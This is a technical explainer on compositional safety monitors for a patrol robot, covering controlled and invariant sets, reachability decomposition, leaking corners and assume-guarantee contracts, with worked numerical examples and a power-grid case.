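The savings grow with the number of regions. For the laboratory labyrinth with ten regions, computing each per-part set took between 111 and 154 seconds, so all ten took less than 26 minutes. Nenchev and Sotiriadis describe the full set as intractable and did not compute it. Even storing it could be impossible. If each of the ten sets consisted of 15 polytopes, a compositional monitor would store 150 polytopes, but writing their combination as a single union could take up to $15^{10}$, or about 600 billion.

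Adding an eleventh region within the existing workspace would require only one more small set. If the workspace had to grow to include the region, engineers would also have to recompute the other ten sets to satisfy condition (ii).

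## Why parts that share one robot can break the equivalence

The small sets can replace the full-system set because, by definition, every command keeps every region's state inside its set. But a patrol succeeds only if the robot chooses to return to each region, and one robot cannot visit two regions at once. Nenchev and Sotiriadis do not work out what their definitions imply for the two-region example. With the numbers in their paper, the result depends on whether the sets must be safe under every command or whether one suitable command is enough.

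### If every command must be safe

As explained earlier, the all-input iteration strips 0.6 metres from every side of the workspace in each round.

| Round | Length of remaining area | Height of remaining area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | none | none |

After the third round, the height would be −0.1, so no positions remain. In the paper's proof, the state also includes the current command, so this happens one round later, in the fourth. The laboratory robot moves at most 0.036 metres per time step in the model, so the iteration would take about 84 rounds to remove its entire workspace of 8 by 6 metres.

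If walls stop the robot, only states with $z_1 = z_2 = 0$ remain, because even an uncertainty of 0.001 passes the limit of 4 after 60 seconds without a visit. The same would be true of any patrol model in which the robot can stay away from a region indefinitely while uncertainty keeps growing.

Proposition 1 then equates two empty sets or, if walls stop the robot, two sets in which all uncertainty is zero. Multiplying a positive number by 0.8 never gives zero, so a real robot's uncertainties stay positive. Both monitors therefore raise an alert at every step.

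### If one suitable command is enough

Controlled sets are more useful for a patrol because they contain the states from which a competent controller could still succeed. Region 1's controlled set is the stepped pyramid described earlier. Its uncertainty limit is 4 inside the observation square and 3.02 wherever the robot needs two steps to reach it.

Only half of the proof still works for controlled sets. If some sequence of commands keeps the whole system within its limits forever, the same sequence keeps each region within its own limit. Every state in the full-system set therefore passes all the per-part checks, so the compositional monitor is sound. The other half fails because the sequence that keeps region 1 within its limit may differ from the one that does so for region 2.

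Suppose the robot is at $(2.5, 1.5)$, halfway between the regions and two steps from either square, and both uncertainties are 3.0. If it heads for region 1, the following happens.

| Time (s) | Position along the workspace | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.17 | 4.56 |

If the robot heads for region 1, it arrives just in time, with $z_1$ at 3.9675, but region 2 fails one second later. Heading for region 2 gives the same result with the regions swapped, and staying in the gap makes both fail. The robot could avoid failure only by observing both regions at the two-second mark, which is impossible because the squares do not overlap. Yet both checks report "healthy", because 3.0 is below the limit of 3.02 in both per-part sets. The compositional monitor is therefore sound but not complete.

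The gap between the two monitors is large. If the robot starts at the midpoint with equal uncertainties for both regions, the full-system controlled set allows each uncertainty to be at most $4/1.15^8$, or about 1.31. When both start at 1.3, the robot can observe region 1 for four seconds, cross to region 2, and then spend seven seconds at each region in turn. Region 2 goes unobserved for the first eight seconds, and its uncertainty reaches 3.98. If the starting value is above 1.31, the first visit can last at most three seconds. Later visits are then also too short to offset the growth during the crossings, and one uncertainty eventually exceeds 4.

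This difference delays the alert. Suppose the robot stalls at the midpoint when both uncertainties are 1.3. The table compares four monitors, including the five-second all-input sets described earlier.

| Monitor | Limit at the midpoint | Alert after |
|---|---|---|
| Full-system controlled set | 1.31 | 1 s |
| Five-second all-input sets, combined | 1.99 | 4 s |
| Per-part controlled sets, combined | 3.02 | 7 s |
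| Threshold on uncertainty | 4 | 9 s |

The per-part controlled sets still give two seconds' warning, but by then the robot has had no way to avoid failure for six seconds.

If the monitor also receives the robot's command, it can detect the conflict at 3.0 immediately, because every command fails at least one check: moving left takes region 2's next state out of its set, moving right does the same for region 1, and standing still does so for both. The monitor is still incomplete, because when both uncertainties are 2.5, standing still passes both checks even though the robot can no longer save both regions.

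### What the patrol paper leaves unresolved

As noted earlier, the sets that Nenchev and Sotiriadis report for the two regions cannot be the fixed point of their printed formula, and the rest of the paper does not resolve this discrepancy. The proof also requires safety under every input. They describe the laboratory calculation as using "universal quantification over inputs", and they list this as one of the two conditions for soundness and completeness in their discussion.

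Their laboratory run suggests the same problem. The robot loitered in part of a labyrinth and neglected two regions, and the monitor recorded an exit from the invariant set. Loitering is an admissible behaviour, so it cannot take a robot out of an all-input invariant set unless a bound or a measurement is wrong. The exit would be consistent with a controlled set or a limited number of rounds, but it does not establish which of these, if either, the program used.

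Anyone with the stored sets could test the state at $(2.5, 1.5)$ with both uncertainties at 3.0. If each per-part set contains this state with some command but the full set contains it with none, the program computed controlled sets, which Proposition 1 does not cover. The authors planned to release their experiment scripts, but no public copy had turned up by early December 2026. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Accepted papers at ICRA & VEHITS!* (2026), which announced that the paper would appear at a robotics conference in Vienna, does not mention code.

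### When "can fail" and "must fail" decompose

As noted earlier, Chen and colleagues proved that analyses of single parts reveal exactly when failure in at least one part is possible. Such analyses can still miss failures that are unavoidable. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ stand for failure in region 1 and region 2, and let $u$ be a whole sequence of commands. Then

$$\exists u\,(F_1 \lor F_2) \iff (\exists u\,F_1) \lor (\exists u\,F_2).$$

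If some sequence makes at least one region fail, that sequence makes a particular region fail, and an analysis of that region alone finds it. For "must fail", the implication runs in only one direction:

$$(\forall u\,F_1) \lor (\forall u\,F_2) \implies \forall u\,(F_1 \lor F_2).$$

The state with both uncertainties at 3.0 shows why the reverse is false. From that state, every sequence makes at least one region fail, but neither region fails under every sequence. Only all-input sets recombine exactly, because they contain the states from which no sequence leads to failure, whereas controlled sets, in a model without disturbances, contain the states from which some sequence avoids failure.

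The results also depend on what counts as failure and on whether the parts share commands. Chen and colleagues found the following for failure at one fixed moment, without disturbances.

| Failure means | Question | Parts share commands | Parts have separate commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one part fails | Can it fail? | exact | exact |
| At least one part fails | Must it fail? | not recoverable | exact |
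| All parts fail together | Can it fail? | not recoverable | exact |
| All parts fail together | Must it fail? | exact | exact |

Separate commands resolve the conflict because each part can use the command it needs. For example, if the patrol had one robot for each region, one robot could go left while the other went right, and 3.0 would be a safe value for both. The exact results become slightly conservative if disturbances act on the parts.

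Chen and colleagues cut the computation time for a car that can only steer from about 80 minutes to 30 seconds. Their example belongs to the last row of the table. The car hits the square obstacle only if both its position coordinates are inside the square at the same time. A patrol fails as soon as one region does, so this result does not show that engineers can compute controlled sets for a patrol in the same way.

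Timing also matters for the obstacle, because the car collides only if both coordinates are within the obstacle's range at the same moment. One may be in range after 0.1 seconds and the other after 0.4 without a collision. To check whether the car must collide at some point during a period, engineers therefore have to combine the sets for each moment before merging the results across moments. This complication does not affect the exact result on whether at least one part can fail.

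### Planning for several deadlines

The conflict between regions is a scheduling problem, and such problems can be very hard even in simple models. *The Cyclic-Routing UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete* (Ho and Ouaknine, 2014) studies a drone that must keep revisiting a set of targets. Each target has a maximum time between visits, and each pair of targets has a fixed flight time. Deciding whether any endless route meets all the deadlines is PSPACE-complete.

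A problem is PSPACE-complete if a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and every other problem solvable within such a limit can be efficiently translated into it. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem. Earlier work had claimed that routing a single drone was NP-complete, a class of problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. Ho and Ouaknine found a counterexample to a crucial step in that work.

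The proof starts from a logic puzzle with an endless series of true-or-false variables, in which the same formula links each block of variables to the next. It translates the puzzle into a map of targets, where the direction in which the drone passes through a group of targets represents "true" or "false". Each condition has a target that the drone has time to visit only if its choices satisfy that condition. Further targets have deadlines that force the choices on one lap to match those on the next. Repeated visits make the problem harder, since the version with a single visit to each target is only NP-complete. If a solution exists, one that repeats also exists, but its full cycle may be too long to write down in a reasonable amount of space.

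In this problem, the drone can satisfy any single target by waiting there, so checks on single targets always succeed, whether or not a route exists for all of them. The patrol problem is similar, but the hardness result does not carry over automatically. A drone's visit takes no time and resets a target's clock completely, whereas one second of observation in the patrol model removes only a fifth of a region's uncertainty, so the length of a visit matters. The patrol robot also moves through a continuous space. The drone's planner chooses the route, while a monitor watches a controller that it does not direct.

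Restricting the possible routes can make the problem easier. Nenchev and Sotiriadis mention earlier work that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a speed controller to keep uncertainty bounded when the robot follows a predefined path. The path fixes the order of visits, so the planner only has to decide how fast to move.

In *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) split the problem by the order of visits instead of by target. To find out whether a robot can reach two regions before a deadline, they first calculate from where and by when it can reach each region separately. They then define a new target, which is to be in one region with enough time left to reach the other. The robot can complete the task if and only if it can reach this new target in time.

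In the patrol example with both uncertainties at 3.0, the robot has two seconds to reach each region. It can reach region 1 just in time but then needs three more seconds to reach region 2, so this calculation detects the conflict. If the targets can be visited in any order, the calculation requires one subproblem for every non-empty group of targets, or 1,023 for ten regions, compared with ten per-part sets. It also covers only a task that ends, so meeting the next deadline at every region does not show that the patrol can continue.

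With an adversarial disturbance, the method also requires that postponing the first target never make the rest of the task easier. Visits before a common deadline meet this condition because postponing the first one only leaves less time for the others. The condition can fail if the rules become stricter after the first visit. For example, a robot that may use a corridor only until it has visited region 1 might benefit from visiting that region later.

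### Checking that the parts agree on a command

Another repair keeps the small sets but compares the commands that they require. Gong, Jeong and Herbert (2024), in *Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition*, apply it to bringing a system to rest. For each part, they calculate how far the state will stray from the resting point under the best control, weighted to enforce a chosen rate of convergence, and find the commands that achieve this best value. If, at every step, some choice of the shared commands achieves the best value for every part, recombining the small calculations gives the exact result for the full system.

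Their algorithm tests this by moving forward from a starting state. At each step it finds the set of suitable commands for each part and intersects these sets. If the intersection is empty, it stops and rejects the starting state. Otherwise it applies a command from the intersection, updates the state and continues to the end of the period.

In a test with three state variables, the direct calculation took 102 seconds. The two smaller calculations took 3.37 seconds and the agreement check took 0.86, so the whole procedure was about 24 times faster. Each part of that system had its own command. When the authors made both parts share one command, the exact region shrank to the resting point alone. They then used a weaker construction, which adds the parts' values instead of taking the larger one. It guarantees that the system can come to rest from a certain set of states but does not recover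 the exact function.

The patrol robot is closer to this harder case because both regions depend on the same two velocity components. At the midpoint, the horizontal velocities that keep each region's next state in its controlled set are as follows.

| Both uncertainties | Safe for region 1 | Safe for region 2 | Safe for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −0.6 to −0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | none |
| 2.5 | −0.6 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
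| 1.3 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 |

At 2.5, the velocities overlap now but will not overlap one second later, when both uncertainties are 2.88, so a check of the current step alone would miss the conflict. Even at 1.3, the robot must choose well, because standing still for a second passes the check but makes failure unavoidable. An algorithm that tries one command from each overlap may reject a state from which another choice would succeed. To recover the full controlled set, it would have to search the possible choices, and the number of combinations can grow quickly as the forecast gets longer.

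"Leaking corners" is control engineers' term for places where a recombined result differs from the true one. In *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025) note that an agreement check from 2023 worked only when the command was a single number. They prove a necessary condition for leaking corners, use it to find the states that may be affected, and recalculate the values there in the full state space. Their procedure handles commands with several components, and it gives accurate results even if it does not identify every affected state in advance.

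Such local repairs save the most work when few states are affected. In the patrol example, at the midpoint with equal uncertainties, the recombined set is wrong for all values between 1.31 and 3.02, over half the range it accepts. The corrections also depend on all the uncertainties together, so with ten regions a program would have to store them in a space with twelve variables.

### Joint sets for competing regions

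Engineers can also compute one controlled set for two regions that compete for the robot. This set accounts for both deadlines, so it excludes the state with both uncertainties at 3.0. However, it takes much more computation. Nenchev and Sotiriadis took 3,319 seconds to compute the full set for two regions. Ten regions form 45 pairs, so computing all the joint sets at the same speed would take about 41 hours, compared with less than 26 minutes for the ten single sets in the laboratory.

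Checking pairs may still not be enough. With the worst-case factors of 0.80 and 1.15, a region's uncertainty stays bounded over time only if the robot observes it for at least a share

$$\frac{\ln 1.15}{\ln 1.15 + \ln(1/0.80)} \approx 0.385$$

of the time. Two regions need 77 per cent, which leaves 23 per cent for travel. Three regions need almost 116 per cent. If their observation sets do not overlap, one robot cannot maintain all three, however close together they are, but every pair could pass a joint check. Adding up these shares is a quick test that engineers can do before computing any sets. A total above 100 per cent proves that the patrol is impossible, while a lower total does not prove that it is possible, because the robot also needs time to travel.

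*Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (Li and Chen, 2019) presents a method that draws a graph of which variables influence which others, then divides the graph into overlapping parts. Within each part, the method treats a missing variable as a disturbance and takes its bounds from the calculations for the other parts. Engineers can choose how many variables each part may contain. Larger parts give more accurate results but take longer to compute. For a car model with five variables, the method makes memory use grow with the third power of the number of grid points per variable instead of the fifth.

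The method does not solve the patrol's problem, although it is designed to err on the side of caution. It begins by projecting the failure states onto each part. In the patrol, every state of region 1 is compatible with failure in region 2, so the projection of "at least one region has failed" covers every state. A monitor based on this projection would always raise an alert. Regions that compete for the same robot therefore have to stay in the same part.

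### A contract for each region

Engineers can avoid some of this computation if the supplier of the black box promises how often the robot will visit. Consider a contract under which the robot leaves each region unobserved for at most 11 steps in a row and then observes it for at least 7. In the worst case, one such cycle multiplies the region's uncertainty by

$$0.8^7 \times 1.15^{11} \approx 0.210 \times 4.652 \approx 0.976.$$

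Because this is less than 1, uncertainty does not build up from one cycle to the next. The uncertainty must also stay below 4 while the robot is away, so it can be at most $4/4.652$, or just under 0.86, when the robot leaves. If it is within this limit at one departure, it will be at the next, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Shorter absences and longer visits lower the uncertainty further.

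For each region, the monitor needs a counter of how long the robot's current absence or visit has lasted. With this counter in the state, the set no longer depends on the robot's exact position, only on whether the robot is observing the region.

| Point in the cycle | Highest uncertainty in the set |
|---|---|
| Departure | 0.86 |
| After 5 seconds of absence | 1.73 |
| Return after 11 seconds | 4 |
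| After 3 seconds of observation | 2.10 |
| After 7 seconds of observation | 0.86 |

The monitor can check both the contract and the uncertainty limit. If a counter reaches 12, the controller has violated the contract, even if the uncertainty is still low. The contract needs both halves. The patrol software in the laboratory stayed in a region until the uncertainty fell to a target level, which limits the uncertainty on departure but not the time until the next visit.

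If each region's set relies only on that region's contract, and the controller satisfies both contracts, then checking the combined set catches every exit from the set for both contracts together. Any command that satisfies both contracts also satisfies each one separately, so it keeps every region within its set.

False alarms remain possible because one region's contract may rule out behaviour that another region's contract allows. Suppose region 1's contract allows absences of up to 15 seconds, followed by at least 7 seconds of observation. Region 2's allows absences of up to 11 seconds, followed by exactly 7 seconds of observation. By itself, region 1's contract permits the region's uncertainty to grow by a factor of 1.71 per cycle. Region 1's set therefore contains no positive uncertainty that the robot could sustain, and the monitor raises constant alerts. Once the patrol is under way,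 however, region 2's contract requires the robot to return to region 1 after 11 seconds, so the two contracts together are safe.

The opposite error occurs when the robot can no longer meet both contracts. Suppose both have the original terms, and the robot starts at the midpoint with both uncertainties at 0.85 and both counters at zero. It must set off immediately to meet both, because it needs 11 seconds to reach the second region (two to reach the first, seven there and two to cross the gap). If it waits for nine seconds, both uncertainties reach 2.99. Each check still reports "healthy", because its own contract requires a visit within the next two seconds. The robot can make only one of these visits in time, and the monitor detects the breach one second before the neglected region exceeds its limit.

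Deriving all the contracts from one schedule prevents them from contradicting each other. Engineers then need to check only once that the schedule allows enough time for every visit and crossing, and the monitor can raise an alert when the robot falls behind. The 18-second patrol satisfies the original contracts but has no time to spare. A 22-second patrol with nine seconds at each region normally leaves each region unobserved for 13 seconds. A contract that allows 14 seconds is still sustainable, since $0.8^9 \times 1.15^{14}$ is about 0.95, so the robot has one second to spare. However, this contract requires the uncertainty on departure to be at most 0.565 instead of just under 0.86.

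## Parts whose states influence one another

Regions that compete for one robot are linked only through its commands, but when smoke from a fire in one region drifts over another, their states are linked directly. Proposition 1 then does not apply, even for all-input sets, because it requires each region's uncertainty to evolve independently. Engineers can merge the linked regions into one larger part, treat the smoke as a disturbance with a known bound, or guarantee a bound for each part and use it when verifying the others.

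### Three ways to account for smoke

Suppose, as before, that smoke adds a tenth of $z_1$ to $z_2$ every second:

$$z_{2,k+1} = \gamma_2(x_k)\,z_{2,k} + 0.1\,z_{1,k}$$

The table shows how each method changes the five-second all-input sets when the robot is in the gap between the observation squares. Without smoke, both limits would be 1.99.

| Method | Highest $z_1$ | Highest $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
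| One joint set for both regions | 1.99 | $1.99 - 0.435\,z_1$ |
| Smoke as a disturbance of up to 0.4 per second | 1.99 | 0.65 |
| Promise that $z_1$ stays below 2 | 0.99 | 1.32 |

The joint set excludes only the states from which a failure within five seconds is possible. But its limit on $z_2$ depends on $z_1$, so the set must include all four state variables, which loses the advantage of small sets. If smoke can drift between all ten regions of the laboratory labyrinth, merging the regions produces the full-system set that engineers wanted to avoid.

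The second method keeps the small sets. While region 1 is within its limit of 4, its smoke adds at most 0.4 per second, and region 2's set must always allow for that much. This cuts region 2's limit by two thirds, even when region 1 is producing almost no smoke.

With the third method, engineers lower region 1's limit from 4 to 2, which halves the worst smoke and doubles region 2's limit. Neither of the two methods that use small sets is better for every state. A monitor that treats smoke as a disturbance accepts $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = 0.5$ but raises an alert at $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 1.2$, while a monitor that relies on the promise does the opposite. Both alerts are unnecessary because both states are in the joint set.

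By the patrol paper's definitions, the two cautious methods are complete but not sound. Nenchev and Sotiriadis write that a similar approach for several robots "remains sound if interactions are conservatively bounded", which is correct only under the other common definition of "sound". They leave accounting for coupling within the per-part calculations to future work.

### Influence in one direction

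If the wind only ever blows from region 1 to region 2, the regions form a cascade, in which each part affects those after it but not those before it. Decardi-Nelson and Liu study controlled invariant sets for such systems. One of their examples links two copies of the doubling system:

$$x_1^+ = 2x_1 + u_1, \qquad x_2^+ = 2x_2 + x_1 + u_2$$

Both states must stay within 5 of zero, and both commands are between −1 and 1. The first part's controlled set is $[-1, 1]$, as before. The second part's controlled set depends on how an engineer treats $x_1$.

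If we treat $x_1$ as an extra input that the controller can choose, the second set is $[-2, 2]$, which makes the combined set too large. At $x_1 = 1$, the only command that keeps the first part in its set is $u_1 = -1$, which holds $x_1$ at 1. The next value of $x_2$ is then at least $2x_2$, so if $x_2$ starts at 0.5, it grows to at least 1, 2, 4 and 8 over the next four steps. A monitor using the combined set would report the state $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.5$ as healthy even though failure is unavoidable.

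If $x_1$ counts as a disturbance instead, the second set is empty, because the disturbance can cancel even the controller's largest input, and the monitor would always raise an alert. The true set lies between the two. It allows $x_2$ from −2 to 0 when $x_1$ is 1, and from 0 to 2 when $x_1$ is −1. The first part helps the controller when it pushes $x_2$ towards zero and hinders it otherwise.

Decardi-Nelson and Liu's algorithm therefore treats the missing variable in both ways. For a chain of three variables, it works as follows:

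1. It divides the chain into overlapping parts, $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_2, x_3)$, and divides each part's state space into cells.
2. It computes the first part's set. For each cell of the second part, it looks up which values of $x_1$ occur in the first set together with that cell's value of $x_2$, and uses that range to compute the second set.
3. It joins cells from the two sets that share the same $x_2$.
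4. It picks out the cells from which the second part might leave its set, and tests them with the full model. It deletes any cell whose possible next states all lie outside the joined set, and repeats the test until it deletes nothing.

The decomposed calculation matched a direct calculation in two examples with three variables each, one linear and one nonlinear. With 256 divisions per variable, the direct calculation for the nonlinear example took more than an hour, and the decomposed calculation scaled better. The largest test was a series of three chemical reactors with two variables each. The decomposed calculation for all six variables took about four hours on one processor core, while the direct method is reportedly intractable beyond four variables.

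The last two steps took about 70 per cent of those four hours. They also complicate monitoring, because they work with cells in all six variables. After the deletions, the final set may no longer be a combination of small sets, so a monitor might have to store it in full. The method was designed for control, and its sets approach the true set from outside, so a monitor using a coarse grid could miss the system's exits from the true set.

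Promises can also form a chain in software. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, prove properties of protocols that coordinate several computers. They use inductive invariants, which play the same role as invariant sets. An inductive invariant is a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every step and implies the safety requirement. In their introductory example, several databases must either all commit a transaction or all abort it. The formula for the databases relies on the assumption that the coordinator commits only after every database has reported that it is prepared, and never orders both a commit and an abort. Dardik and Kang use a second formula to prove that the coordinator behaves this way. The two formulas together form an inductive invariant for the whole protocol. Dardik and Kang also applied the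 method, with some manual work, to an industrial protocol from MongoDB, a database company, that they describe as beyond existing automatic methods. They leave promises that depend on each other to future work.

### Mutual promises

When the influence runs both ways, each part's promise depends on the other's. Take the system

$$x_1^+ = 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + w_1, \qquad x_2^+ = 0.5x_2 + 0.3x_1 + w_2,$$

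where the disturbances $w_1$ and $w_2$ are between −1 and 1. Suppose each part promises to stay within 5 of zero as long as the other does. Both promises are correct, because the largest possible next value is $0.5 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 5 + 1 = 5$.

In the system above, the next value of $x_1$ depends on the current value of $x_2$. If both states are within 5 at the start, both are within 5 one step later. They are then within 5 at the second step because they were at the first, and so on. This argument requires checking the starting state and checking that one step preserves the bounds, but it is not circular. It would be circular if each bound depended on the other at the same instant. For example, if the only rule is that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, then each is within 5 whenever the other is, but both could be 100.

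The bound of 5 is also the smallest that can hold forever, because both states approach 5 from any starting point if both disturbances stay at 1.

The argument requires more care without discrete steps. Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023), in *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*, warn that mutual guarantees can become circular in continuous time. Suppose two quantities start at zero and change at the rates $\dot x_1 = 2\sqrt{x_2}$ and $\dot x_2 = 2\sqrt{x_1}$. Each stays at zero for as long as the other does, but the equations also have the solution $x_1 = x_2 = t^2$, in which both leave zero immediately. This can happen because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. Tan and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that the rates of change not vary infinitely steeply with the state.

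### Finding bounds for a power grid

Engineers call such a pair of statements an assume-guarantee contract, in which the part guarantees one bound if its surroundings satisfy another. Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2018; not the Chen and colleagues discussed earlier) prove the general result in *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. Suppose a control law keeps each part in its own set whenever its neighbours' outputs are within the assumed bounds, and no state in any set produces an output beyond the bound that its neighbours assume. The product of all the sets is then invariant for the whole network. The proof uses the same step-by-step argument, showing that if the assumptions hold up to some time, the guarantees hold for one step longer.

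To find suitable bounds, they calculate a function $\lambda_i$ for each part, which converts the bound on its neighbours into the bound that the part can guarantee. The contracts are valid if no part's guarantee exceeds what the others assume:

$$\lambda_i(\text{bounds on the neighbours}) \le \text{bound assumed for part } i$$

In the example above, if one state stays within $y$, the other can guarantee $0.6y + 2$. The factor 0.6 is the gain, which measures how strongly a neighbour's bound affects the part's own. For two parts with constant gains and some disturbance, valid bounds exist exactly when the product of the gains is less than 1. Here it is 0.36, and the smallest valid bound is

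$$\frac{2 + 0.6 \times 2}{1 - 0.36} = 5.$$

For networks, a program samples each $\lambda_i$ at a grid of neighbour bounds and then searches for a consistent combination. Computation time grows in proportion to the number of parts if each has only a few neighbours, but exponentially with the number of neighbours of a single part. The program can treat neighbours whose influences add together as a single neighbour.

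The 2018 paper applies the method to a standard test grid with nine buses, the points where power lines meet generators or consumers. The three generator buses have two state variables each and the six load buses have one each, for a total of twelve state variables. Each bus guarantees a bound on its phase angle, through which neighbouring buses affect one another. In simulation, a safety filter kept the generators' frequency within 0.005 radians per second of its target throughout. A follow-up, *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Network Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), uses a bound of 0.05 radians per second, about 0.008 hertz, and again reports no violation on the nine-bus grid.

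The follow-up also simulates sudden damage to a 39-bus model of the New England grid. When one load bus disconnected, the frequency briefly exceeded its bound before the controller could plan a transition to a new operating point. The paper attributes this partly to an inaccurate model of the grid just after the loss. Once the new plan was in place, the frequency stayed within bounds. When a power line failed instead, the system stayed within its planned limits throughout. A contract is valid only for the network it was computed for, and losing a bus or a line changes that network.

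Both papers are about control, and their results do not carry over directly to monitoring. Each bus has its own controllable load, so the buses do not compete for a command as the patrol regions do. The method also favours small sets, while a monitor needs large ones to avoid needless alerts. If the permitted limit in the two-variable example were 10, the whole permitted square would be invariant, because the next value is at most $0.8 \times 10 + 1 = 9$. A monitor that used the smallest valid bound would raise an alert at a value of 6, although the system would be in no danger.

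### A safe system that contracts reject

A slightly different system shows what bounds on separate parts leave out:

$$x_1^+ = 0.5x_1 + 0.6x_2 + w_1, \qquad x_2^+ = 0.5x_2 - 0.6x_1 + w_2$$

The disturbances have the same bounds as before. If both parts are required to stay within $M$, the state $x_1 = x_2 = M$ is allowed, and the next value of $x_1$ can be $1.1M + 1$, which is always more than $M$. Different bounds $M_1$ and $M_2$ also fail. They would have to satisfy $M_1 \ge 1.2M_2 + 2$ and $M_2 \ge 1.2M_1 + 2$, which together give $M_1 \ge 1.44M_1 + 4.4$, and no positive $M_1$ satisfies this.

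The system is nevertheless stable. Without disturbances, each step rotates the point $(x_1, x_2)$ by about 50 degrees around zero and multiplies its distance from zero by $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.78$. The disturbances can add at most $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to this distance. A disc of radius $r$ is therefore invariant if

$$0.78r + 1.41 \le r,$$

which, without rounding, holds for every $r$ of at least 6.46. If both states must stay within 7, a disc of radius 6.5 fits inside the permitted square and proves that the system is safe from any state in the disc.

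The contracts fail because they leave out signs. A positive $x_2$ pushes $x_1$ up, but a positive $x_1$ then pushes $x_2$ down, so the two cannot keep reinforcing each other. A bound on $|x_1|$ does not capture this. If the minus sign were a plus, the contract calculation would be the same, but the system would be unstable. Starting from $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ with no disturbance, both states would grow by 10 per cent per step and pass 7 after 21 steps. Contracts that use only these bounds give the same result for both systems, so they have to reject both.

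No rectangle around zero is invariant for this system, so better bounds for the separate parts would not solve the problem. In the disc, the range allowed for $x_2$ shrinks as $x_1$ approaches the edge, and engineers have to merge the parts to find such a set.

### Negotiating the bounds

Tan and colleagues search for contracts through an exchange between neighbouring parts, without a central optimization. Each part calculates how much influence from its neighbours it can tolerate, then uses that limit to calculate the smallest region in which its state is guaranteed to stay. If a neighbour's guaranteed region is larger than the part can tolerate, the neighbour is given a stricter limit and the calculation repeats. The method is meant to prove safety for systems whose control laws are already known.

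One example is a ring of identical rooms. Each room starts between 24 and 26 degrees and must stay between 20 and 30.

| Round | Tolerated deviation of neighbours from 25 degrees | Promised deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.19 |

In the first round, the guarantees for the rooms are too weak. In the second, with a permitted deviation of 2.10, the guarantee for every room is stronger than its neighbours require, which proves that all the rooms are safe. Because the rooms are identical, the calculation involves only one room and its two neighbours, so it takes no longer for a thousand rooms than for ten. However, a monitor based on the final guarantee would raise an alert at 26.2 degrees, well below the limit of 30.

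In a line of four vehicles, the check calculates limits on speed differences from back to front. The last vehicle can tolerate a difference of at most 0.86 between the speed of the vehicle ahead of it and that of the leader. This restricts the vehicle ahead, which in turn restricts the next. The first follower can tolerate a difference of only 0.14, but the vehicle ahead of it is the leader, so the difference is always zero. Because the limits tighten toward the front, a longer line may fail the check even if it is safe.

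Tan and colleagues prove that the negotiation finds compatible contracts whenever they exist in the chosen mathematical form, provided that the network has no loops or its parts are identical. Identical parts all get the same contract. In other networks, the method may miss valid contracts, but finding compatible ones still proves safety. They stress that failing to find contracts never proves that a system is unsafe, and suggest grouping several parts into one and trying again.

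The rotating system shows why this advice is useful. With a limit of 7, the first part can tolerate $x_2$ up to 4.17. If the second part must keep $x_2$ within 4.17, it can tolerate $x_1$ only up to 1.81. If the first part must then keep $x_1$ within 1.81, it cannot withstand even its own disturbance, so the negotiation fails. Engineers can find the disc by grouping the two parts.

Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025) use a similar exchange in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. They measure each part's resilience, the largest disturbance under which it still meets its requirement, and convert this into a limit on its neighbours. A requirement can be to stay in a set or, for instance, to reach a target by a deadline. For two parts, they prove that if the procedure stops, its contracts are correct and allow the largest possible influences among bounds symmetric around zero.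 This method also proves requirements, and its guarantees cover a fixed number of steps, as the five-second sets do.

### Finding the part that broke its promise

None of these contract papers includes a runtime monitor, but a monitor could check each promise separately. Coupling makes its alerts harder to interpret, because a part with no fault can leave its set when a neighbour breaks a promise. In the first two-variable system, suppose a fault moves $x_1$ to 8 while $x_2$ is 4. One step later, $x_2$ can reach $0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 8 + 1 = 5.4$, which exceeds its bound of 5 even though the second part is working correctly.

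A monitor that reports only current violations might then identify both parts as faulty, or only the second if $x_1$ has already recovered. To find the source, the monitor has to record which part left its set first. It can also use the model to calculate the disturbance that would explain each step. For the second part, the required disturbance is $5.4 - 2 - 2.4 = 1$, which is within the allowed range. If $x_1$ jumped to 8 from a state in which both variables were within 5, the same calculation for the first part gives at least $8 - 2.5 - 1.5 = 4$, four times the allowed disturbance.

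## Checking the sets during operation and testing the monitor on a robot

The patrol monitor tests every region separately at each time step, so each alert lists the regions at risk. The test is simple enough to run on a small robot, and Nenchev and Sotiriadis tried it on one that patrolled a labyrinth. Their monitor only raises alerts, whereas other systems use a similar check to replace a dangerous command or switch to a backup plan.

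### One pass through the online check

Nenchev and Sotiriadis give the online procedure as Algorithm 2. At every time step, the monitor does the following:

1. It reads the robot's position, the uncertainty of each region and, if available, the current command.
2. For each region, it combines the position, that region's uncertainty and the command into one point, and tests whether the point lies in the region's stored set.
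3. If the point for every region is in its set, it returns "healthy".
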